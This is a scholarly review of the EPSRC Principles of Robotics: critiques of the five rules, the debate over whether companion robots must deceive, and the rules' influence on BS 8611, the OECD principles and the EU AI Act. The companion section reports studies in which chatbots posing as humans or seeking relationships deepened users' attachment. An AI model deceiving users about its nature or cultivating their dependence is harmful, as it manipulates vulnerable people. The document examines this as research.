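Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, agreed with the general direction of the Principles and wanted to revise them rather than start afresh. He mainly objected that they mix legal obligations with ethical demands. An action can be legal but unethical, or the reverse, so readers need to know which kind each rule is. Otherwise a designer might treat a rule as advice when the law already punishes people who break it. Drafters who mostly repeat the law may also leave out duties that go beyond it.

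Müller's criticism is strongest on the second Principle, under which designers should comply with laws and fundamental rights "as far as is practicable". Having obeyed the law as far as was practicable is not normally a defence in court, and Müller wanted the drafters to explain the phrase or remove it. They mistakenly applied the same qualification to rights, which designers may have to balance against a robot's usefulness, and to statutes, which designers must obey. Stating the legal duties first and then any further ethical demands, as Müller proposed, would correct this.

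Müller's criticism of the first Principle holds only in part. He thought it essentially restated European law, under which states may have weapons of war and private persons may obtain licences for some small firearms. But the rule appears to go further, because it has no exception for licensed private weapons. In a note she added to her paper in 2023, Bryson wrote that it also excludes lethal police robots, because police may kill only in self-defence and robots have no selves to defend. She overlooked that police may also use force to defend other people, such as hostages. The rule does not mention police, and Müller had said that the drafters should make any such restriction explicit. He underestimated what the rule adds to the law, but a reader would struggle to work out what it adds.

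Müller's criticism is weakest against the fifth Principle. He called it a clear restatement of an existing obligation, since people and companies are liable for their actions whether or not a rule demands it. But a person can be liable and still be impossible to find, which is why the drafters wanted robots to be as traceable as cars. Müller quoted only the semi-legal wording, which sounds like a rule about liability, and not the plain version, which makes the demand for traceability clearer. He was right, however, to doubt that only one person is responsible, because the user, seller and manufacturer may all be liable at once.

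### A safe robot on a hospital ward

Under the third Principle, robots should be safe, as other products are. In *EPSRC principles of robotics*, the philosopher Boddington (2017) argued that safety is a minimum that consumer law already requires, and that a product can be safe in itself and still harm the system around it.

Her example is a hospital robot that helps elderly patients to drink. Dehydration is common and serious on wards and can make patients confused. The robot never spills a drink, scalds anyone or gives too much. But patients who drink more may wet the bed more often. Staff may then fit catheters, which can leave patients incontinent, and patients who become incontinent in hospital rarely recover. They may need specialist accommodation before they can leave, so they occupy beds that others need. Other patients may fall on the way to the toilet. These effects get worse as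 the robot gets better at its task.

Boddington cited research on incontinence and falls, but the robot is imaginary. A hospital would also have to weigh the harm against the benefits of better hydration. A diligent care assistant who persuaded patients to drink more could start the same chain of events, but the assistant might also notice that a patient needed the toilet and help her get there, while the robot would only bring drinks.

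Boddington also argues that if humans are responsible agents and robots are not, a hospital that replaces an assistant with a robot removes a responsible agent from the ward. The assistant's responsibilities then pass to other people or get overlooked. Managers who would have blamed an assistant for carelessness may treat the same failure as a problem with operating a machine. They may also be unaware of some of the assistant's work. Junior staff show patients that they care through conversation and body language while doing routine jobs, and if a formal audit doesn't record this, nobody will reassign it.

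The drafters had a partial answer, because their commentary allows users and owners to be responsible as well as manufacturers. Bryson also thought that existing law should be adequate. These points help after an accident, but in the drinking example the machine works properly and perhaps nobody has broken the law.

The objection therefore holds against a rule that deals only with the product. Boddington proposed testing robots where they will work, with manufacturers and users looking for such problems together. She also wanted designers to respect local rules, such as the standards of dignity and person-centred care in Britain's National Health Service. These additions are practical, but her proposal to widen "safety" to include psychological, social and moral values is harder to use, because a manufacturer can test for scalds before selling a robot but can hardly certify that it will never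 disturb a social norm on any ward.

### Do companion robots need to deceive?

Some roboticists objected to the fourth Principle because they thought their robots had to deceive people to work. A companion robot might relieve loneliness, for example, only if its owner believed that it cared. Bryson called this an empirical question. Researchers would first have to show that people cannot become emotionally engaged without deception, which she thought unlikely, since people care about fictional characters and about objects that obviously cannot think. If they did, people could then debate whether the benefits justified the deception.

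Prescott largely shared her view of the psychology. Someone watching a film can feel real emotion without believing that the events are happening, and the same may be true of someone with a robot. But unlike her, he concluded that if people form bonds with machines they know to be machines, transparency may do little to change how they behave.

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested whether ordinary people understand a robot better when they can see how it makes decisions. The study used a small tracked robot that searched for humans and had six "drives", or goals, including avoiding obstacles, detecting people and sleeping to save its battery. A screen could show which drive was active at each moment.

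In the first experiment, 45 people watched a video of the robot lasting about five minutes. For 23 of them, the video included the display. All 45 then described what the robot was doing and why, and a researcher who did not know who had seen the display scored their answers from 0 to 6. The average score was 1.86 without the display and 3.39 with it (p = 0.0065). In the second experiment, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself for at least three minutes. The average was 1.89 without the display and 3.52 with it (p = 0.0013).

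So the display helped, although many people still misunderstood the robot. One suspected that it might be about to throw something into a bucket. Of the people who saw the display in the video, 65% thought that the robot was "thinking", compared with 36% of the others (p = 0.05), although the researchers had expected the display to make people less inclined to describe the robot in human terms. In the live experiment the difference was much smaller and not statistically significant. The display had no significant effect on how intelligent people thought the robot was. In a later experiment, described in *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot speak its choices aloud and found that this improved understanding about as much as the display had.

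These experiments show that designers can make a machine easier to understand. They do not settle the dispute over companions, because the participants already knew they were watching a robot and had no relationship with it.

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the point in dispute in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. In two randomised studies, 492 students in Germany exchanged written answers to personal questions with a partner for about 15 minutes. The partner's answers came either from real people or from PaLM 2, a since-superseded Google language model that played fictional students. Participants rated how close they felt to the partner on a nine-point scale.

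When everyone believed that their partner was human, the AI did better than real people in emotional conversations, with an average rating of 4.48 against 3.85. The AI had revealed more about "itself". Telling participants that their partner was an AI reduced closeness slightly. They still felt about one step closer to it by the end, compared with about 1.3 steps for those who thought it was human.

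Deception therefore made the bond somewhat stronger but was not necessary for it. The study is limited as evidence about the fourth Principle because Kleinert and colleagues measured only the first 15 minutes of a relationship and excluded people with mental health problems, although the rule is meant to protect vulnerable users.

How an AI behaves may matter at least as much as what people know about it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment that varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users. Relationship-seeking raised every measure of attachment, and the effect peaked when it was moderate rather than extreme. In *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot* (2026), Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues report another experiment, in which people's reactions depended on how good and how human-like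 the responses seemed.

Reminding users that they are talking to a machine might backfire. The media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that people confide in chatbots partly because a machine will not judge or tease them, and that confiding deepens attachment. Reminders could also distress people who rely on a chatbot for support and are sad that it is not human. These claims are inferred from related research, not from a trial of reminders. In a small experiment with 22 adults, reported by PsyPost, participants disclosed more to a chatbot introduced as human, which suggests the opposite about confiding.

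The benefits of artificial companions are uncertain too. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, mention evidence of better mood and short-term relief from loneliness, but also reports of emotional dependence and self-harm. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults that found talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier. If companions do not reliably relieve loneliness, the case for deceiving people with them is weak.

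Most of this evidence comes from text chatbots, and a robot with a body may affect people differently. Wortham and colleagues found that people reported more emotion when they saw the team's robot in person than on video. With that caution, the evidence supports Bryson against the roboticists who said they needed deception. It also supports Prescott's doubt about how much transparency can achieve. An owner who knows exactly what her robot is may still be willing to pay when it begs for an upgrade, so her protection depends mainly on the ban on exploiting vulnerable users.

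### Weapons, humanism and a missing definition

Winfield regretted the weapons rule's exception for national security, whereas Müller criticised the restriction itself. He argued that states may lawfully, and arguably ethically, design weapons, so the drafters needed a special argument for why robotic weapons are worse than others. He understood why roboticists wanted to avoid involvement in weapons, but thought that this might be neither possible nor ethical.

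Bryson added to the drafters' practical case for the exception, arguing that unenforceable laws are useless or even harmful and noting that Britain was the world's sixth-largest arms-dealing nation in 2014. That is a fair defence of a compromise, but it left a serious gap. The rule gives no guidance on military robots, so it does not address whether a machine may decide to kill. Veruggio clearly opposed letting machines make that decision.

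Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, made the most sweeping criticism, arguing that the Principles had failed to last because their drafters started without an adequate understanding of what it means to be human. He asked whether the Principles were defending an obsolete humanism. That question is legitimate and resembles Gunkel's doubts about using the "human" as a standard, but the rules can largely be applied without answering it. Someone injured by a robot needs a person or company to sue, and a court can identify one without a theory of human nature. Bryson also insisted that the rules were about present policy.

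In *Analysis of the EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, Gning, Davis and colleagues (2017) drew the five rules as a diagram and concluded that they overlap and do not reflect the real ethical challenges of future research. The rules do overlap. For example, a robot that records its owner at home raises issues of privacy, security and transparency. But the overlap does little harm unless the rules conflict.

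The Principles also never define "robot". Another critic argued that without a clear and flexible definition they would be poorly suited to future technology. How much this matters depends on the rule. A manufacturer should make a safe machine whatever it is called, but officials running a register would have to decide whether it covered drones, robot vacuum cleaners and laboratory prototypes. Müller noted that some robots are never sold and so are not products in the legal sense, and Bryson conceded that a unique work of art could be a robot without resembling a commercial product. Chatbots make the problem more pressing because the Principles may not apply to machines without bodies, yet people now form the kind of attachment to chatbots that worried the drafters when they wrote the fourth rule.

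## How much did roboethics and the Principles shape later standards, laws and AI ethics?

The Principles had a definite effect on one British standard and on the code of one American trade association, judging by acknowledgements or nearly identical wording, which are the best evidence of borrowing. The Roadmap has been cited, but a citation shows only that later authors knew of the work. Most of the supposed influence on governments rests on resemblance. This proves little by itself, because dozens of groups have now written principles for robots or AI, and they may have reached the same rules by working on the same problems.

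### The British Standard BS 8611

In April 2016 the British Standards Institution (BSI) published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design and application of robots. Boden and colleagues wrote that it incorporates the Principles, and Bryson (2016) called it "heavily influenced" by them in a blog post. These writers all helped draft the Principles, but outsiders' accounts support them. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a clause-by-clause guide for the machinery trade, says that clause 5 draws on the Principles "and other sources". The Guardian's *Do no harm, don't discriminate* (2016) quotes three of the standard's opening principles, which repeat the Principles' rules on killing, responsible agents and finding out who is responsible almost word for word. The quotation does not include the Principles' exception for national security, though the newspaper may have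 cut it.

Winfield, who helped write the Principles, sat on the BSI working group and helped bring them into the standard. Bryson, who attended two or three of the group's meetings as an observer, gave him much of the credit for keeping them in view. The other members still had to accept them, but adoption by a group with no connection to the Principles would have been stronger evidence of their appeal.

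BS 8611 turns broad rules into a procedure that resembles an ordinary safety assessment. *RoboTed* (2020), a case study in ethical risk assessment, defines an ethical hazard as "a potential source of ethical harm". The ethical risk is the probability of that harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. Winfield's *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI* counts 20 hazards and risks in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal group includes deception, loss of trust, breaches of privacy, addiction and unemployment.

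A table lists each hazard with its risk, ways to reduce that risk and ways to check that they work. One hazard is a robot trusting a human it should not, with the risk that somebody malicious or incompetent takes control. The designer should model appropriate human control and make sure that the robot can reach a safe state whatever else it is doing. Software verification and expert guidance then show whether these measures work.

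The standard also offers a general benchmark, that a robot should pose no more ethical risk than a human operator doing the same thing. This benchmark is easy to understand but may be too narrow for Boddington's hospital robot, which could offer a drink as safely as a care assistant and still cause harm afterwards.

BS 8611 goes further than the Principles on deception. The fourth Principle forbids deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users. The standard, Bryson noted, lists deception as a hazard whether or not anybody intended it. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, gave the Guardian the example of nursery school children who had bonded with small robots and thought them more cognitively able than the family pet. If nobody meant to exploit the children, the fourth Principle would hardly apply, but a designer who followed BS 8611 would have to consider the effect.

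The standard also covers robots that learn, which had troubled the Roadmap's editors. Two identical robots may learn different things and then pose different risks, so designers and operators should be able to identify which machines have changed.

BS 8611 is guidance, and no company may claim to comply with it, so there is no list of compliant robots to show how many designers use it. Its foreword excludes "non-embodied autonomous systems", which leaves out chatbots.

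BS 8611:2023 replaced the 2016 edition on 27 March 2023, according to a catalogue entry for BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016). In its proposal for the revision, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, BSI explained that new types of robot had brought new ethical hazards. The new edition updates the table of hazards, the clause on verification and clause 5 (BSI, 2023). Because clause 5 contained the Principles in the 2016 edition, and BSI's announcement does not mention them, their adoption is certain only for that edition.

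### Silicon Valley's five laws

Silicon Valley Robotics, an industry association, launched a Good Robot Design Council in November 2016 with its own "5 Laws of Robotics". The announcement, Robohub's *What is good robot design?* (2016), acknowledges that the association adapted them from the Principles. The association evidently worked from the plain version, because it kept the sentence on finding out who is responsible for a robot and made only small changes to most of the others. For example, in the law on vulnerable users, it changed the illusion of "intent" to the illusion of "agency".

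The association also made two more important changes. It added that robots should be reliable and should "not misrepresent their capabilities", which partly makes up for the plain version's omission of the demand for transparency. It also dropped the exception for national security, so its first law simply opposes designing robots as weapons. It gave no reason, but its announcement was about service robots for homes, workplaces and holidays, so it may have had fewer military roboticists to persuade than the British drafters did.

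In Robohub's *The 5 Laws of Robotics* (2023), Andra Keay, the association's managing director, proposed a shorter set of rules, under which robots should not kill, should obey the law, and should be good products, truthful and identifiable. Her explanation of the rule on killing again includes an exception, allowing "lawful exclusions" for defence forces or first responders. This exception is broader than the British one, because first responders deal with civil emergencies as well as threats to national security.

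Keay's wording also returns to addressing robots, which was the main fault the British group had found in Asimov. The difference is mostly one of style, because she explains each law as a duty of companies or owners and rejects the idea of programming a few global rules into every machine. Her demand for truthfulness protects everyone, whereas the fourth Principle singles out vulnerable users. Her examples of untruthfulness include a robot that claims to be someone's friend and one that does not disclose how many people may be listening. She wrote that her guidelines "most closely match" the Principles, which suggests that she had also reached some of the same conclusions independently.

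### Citations and shared people

When Boden and colleagues listed the effects of the Principles, they included a mention in Wikipedia's article on Asimov's laws and a citation in a 2015 paper on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, who wrote the paper, were influential in AI safety. But they cited the Principles only as one of several projects on the role of computer scientists in the law and ethics of AI, and did not adopt the five rules.

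The link with the IEEE is through Winfield. The IEEE Standards Association began a global initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems in April 2016. The Sanremo symposium had led another part of the IEEE to form a roboethics committee twelve years earlier. More than 1,000 volunteers wrote the initiative's discussion document, *Ethically Aligned Design*, and 14 working groups began to draft standards. Winfield chaired the group on transparency, whose work the IEEE later issued as IEEE 7001-2021.

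This standard concerns a different kind of transparency from the fourth Principle. Winfield's group wanted people to be able to find out why a robot made a particular decision, not just that it is a machine. An elderly woman should be able to ask her care robot "why did you just do that?" and get a simple answer. The group set measurable levels of transparency for users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and the wider public, because each needs different information. Winfield traced the project to a general principle in *Ethically Aligned Design* rather than to the British rules.

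Winfield wrote that accident investigators would need logs from something like an aircraft's flight recorder. The Roadmap had recommended the same thing for humanoids in 2006. Winfield knew the Roadmap, but here he cited his own proposal for an "ethical black box", so it is uncertain whether the Roadmap influenced him.

Roboticists still cite the EURON Roadmap as a landmark. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) presents the results of a 2023 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. Its short history of the field mentions the coining of "roboethics" and the EURON Roadmap, but the paper does not build on the earlier document's eight areas or its recommendations. It cites the 2023 edition of BS 8611 but not the Principles.

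The two roadmaps nevertheless have much in common. Both came from meetings of specialists in several disciplines, list open problems, and make people responsible for robots. The Dagstuhl group also named who should solve the more urgent problems and roughly when, which would have made the 2006 document more useful. For instance, it expected legislators, regulators and professional bodies to set up reporting of irresponsible incidents in the medium term.

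### Are the OECD's principles the same five?

Bryson has made the largest claim for the Principles' influence. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) dates from May 2019, and G20 leaders welcomed AI principles drawn from it the following month. In a March 2023 note, Bryson wrote that the UK had introduced "these same five principles" in 2011. By her account, the OECD swapped the third and fourth, replaced the rule on weapons with one on human wellbeing, and improved the text, for example by mentioning sustainability.

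The table sets the British rules beside the 2019 headings, which HR Policy Association's *OECD Releases Recommendations for Responsible Stewardship of Artificial Intelligence* reproduces.

| Principles of Robotics | OECD principles | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No robots designed mainly to kill or harm, except for national security | 1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Hardly at all |
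| 2. Human responsibility; compliance with law and rights, including privacy | 2. Human-centred values and fairness | Well on law and rights; fairness is new |
| 3. Safety and security | 4. Robustness, security and safety | Very well |
| 4. No deception that exploits vulnerable users; transparent machine nature | 3. Transparency and explainability | In part |
| 5. An identified person with legal responsibility | 5. Accountability | Well in aim; the OECD does not ask for a named person |

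The two texts have matched more closely on law and rights since 2019, because the OECD now names privacy in its second heading, as the British drafters did in their second rule. On transparency, the OECD expects those who build and run AI to make people aware when they are dealing with it, which is close to the fourth Principle. But the OECD is mainly concerned with decisions. Digital Watch's *OECD Council adopts AI recommendations* summarises the aim as enabling people to understand and challenge what an AI system has produced. The fourth Principle does not provide this kind of transparency, which a person refused a loan would need. Nor does the OECD's transparency principle require manufacturers to stop a robot pet from exploiting its owner's affection, which is a concern of the fourth Principle.

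The claim is weakest on the first rule, which covers weapons, because the OECD's heading on growth and well-being does not mention them. Bryson argued that the OECD had made explicit what the British text implied, that technology should serve human wellbeing. The drafting history gives her some support, since the first of the group's seven messages, on the immense good that robots can do, was originally a "0th" rule. But that message encourages responsible research and does not require a robot to benefit anyone, so the OECD's principle replaces the weapons rule rather than rewording it.

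Even the good matches do not show where the OECD got its ideas, because it could have found the same themes in many places. Winfield surveyed ten sets of principles in December 2017, seven of them published that year, and found that they had much in common. His longer list, published on Robohub as *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019), includes several sets from March and April 2019 that cover privacy, transparency and accountability, among them the guidelines of the European Commission's expert group.

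Australia's draft principles of April 2019, also on Winfield's list, resemble the British rules more closely than the OECD's do. Under them, "civilian" AI must not be designed to harm or deceive people, it must comply with the law and protect privacy, and the people responsible for it should be identifiable. Winfield did not trace the Australian draft to the Principles, and Bryson did not mention it. Bryson's claim is right about which came first and partly right about the content, but it does not show that the later principles were derived from the British ones.

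### The European Parliament and "electronic persons"

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics by more than three to one, though sources disagree about the exact vote. The official summary, the Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* both give 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions.

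Several of its proposals resemble the Principles. According to the summary on Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work, members wanted humans to control intelligent machines at all times. They also wanted special attention to emotional bonds between robots and children, elderly people or people with disabilities. They called for a European system to register advanced robots and suggested compulsory insurance like that for cars. The British drafters had also used cars as the model for their register.

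But the resolution also asked the European Commission to explore a long-run legal status for robots, under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. This conflicts with the second and fifth Principles, under which a robot is never legally responsible. It could also have helped the people behind a robot avoid paying for damage, unless the law required them to provide the robot with money or insurance.

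Winfield opposed personhood for robots, calling it "the solution to a problem that doesn't exist" in Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017). He pointed out that the draft's own code of conduct for roboticists stressed that humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, which the British group had regarded as fundamental in 2010. He welcomed the agreement but did not claim that the Parliament had taken the point from the Principles.

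The Commission could reject the recommendations if it gave reasons, and electronic personhood never became EU law. The Parliament changed course in October 2020, when it recommended making the operators of high-risk AI liable for damage, as The Nomad Today reported in *EU Parliament recommends stricter liability rules for AI operators*. In its resolution on civil liability, it stated that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also places its duties on the companies and organisations that supply or use AI. European law is therefore consistent with the British group's position on responsibility, but there is no evidence that the Principles caused this.

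### Telling people that they are dealing with a machine

Article 50 of the AI Act contains a legal duty similar to the fourth Principle. Anyone who supplies an AI system meant to interact directly with people must design it so that those people are informed they are dealing with an AI. Under the Act as adopted, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. The duty covers chatbots, which the Principles may not, but it does not cover robots that contain no AI.

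The Act is stricter in one respect, because Article 50 requires suppliers to make sure people know what a robot is, whereas under the fourth Principle people need only be able to find out. Suppliers are exempt where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, as it probably would be for the many robots that look like machines. Someone with dementia may still mistake a robot cat for a real one, and the Act's preamble advises suppliers to consider people who are vulnerable through age or disability if the system is meant for them. Article 50 does not require suppliers to disclose what the robot was made to do, which the British commentary said owners should perhaps be able to learn.

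The other half of the fourth Principle corresponds to Article 5, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A robot pet that begged a confused owner for paid upgrades might break this rule if the losses were large enough, but the fourth Principle has no such threshold.

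The preamble cites the Commission expert group's 2019 guidelines as a source of ethical principles, including the idea that people should know when they are dealing with an AI. It does not mention the Principles of Robotics.

### A register of robots

The Parliament's request for a European register of robots did not lead to the kind of register the fifth Principle describes. The AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, but it lists systems and the organisations that supply or use them, not each machine and its keeper. Keay was still recommending a robot registry in 2023, with licence plates and a database of owners and operators, and remarked that almost every other vehicle already had to be registered in some way.

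Drones are the main exception. Bryson noted in 2016 that some countries had begun to require licences for them, and credited the British group with predicting the problem, though not with inspiring the rules. Since 2019, Britain has required most drone operators to register and to label their aircraft with an identification number. If a drone damages a house, the number can help the owner trace the operator, as a number plate would with a car.
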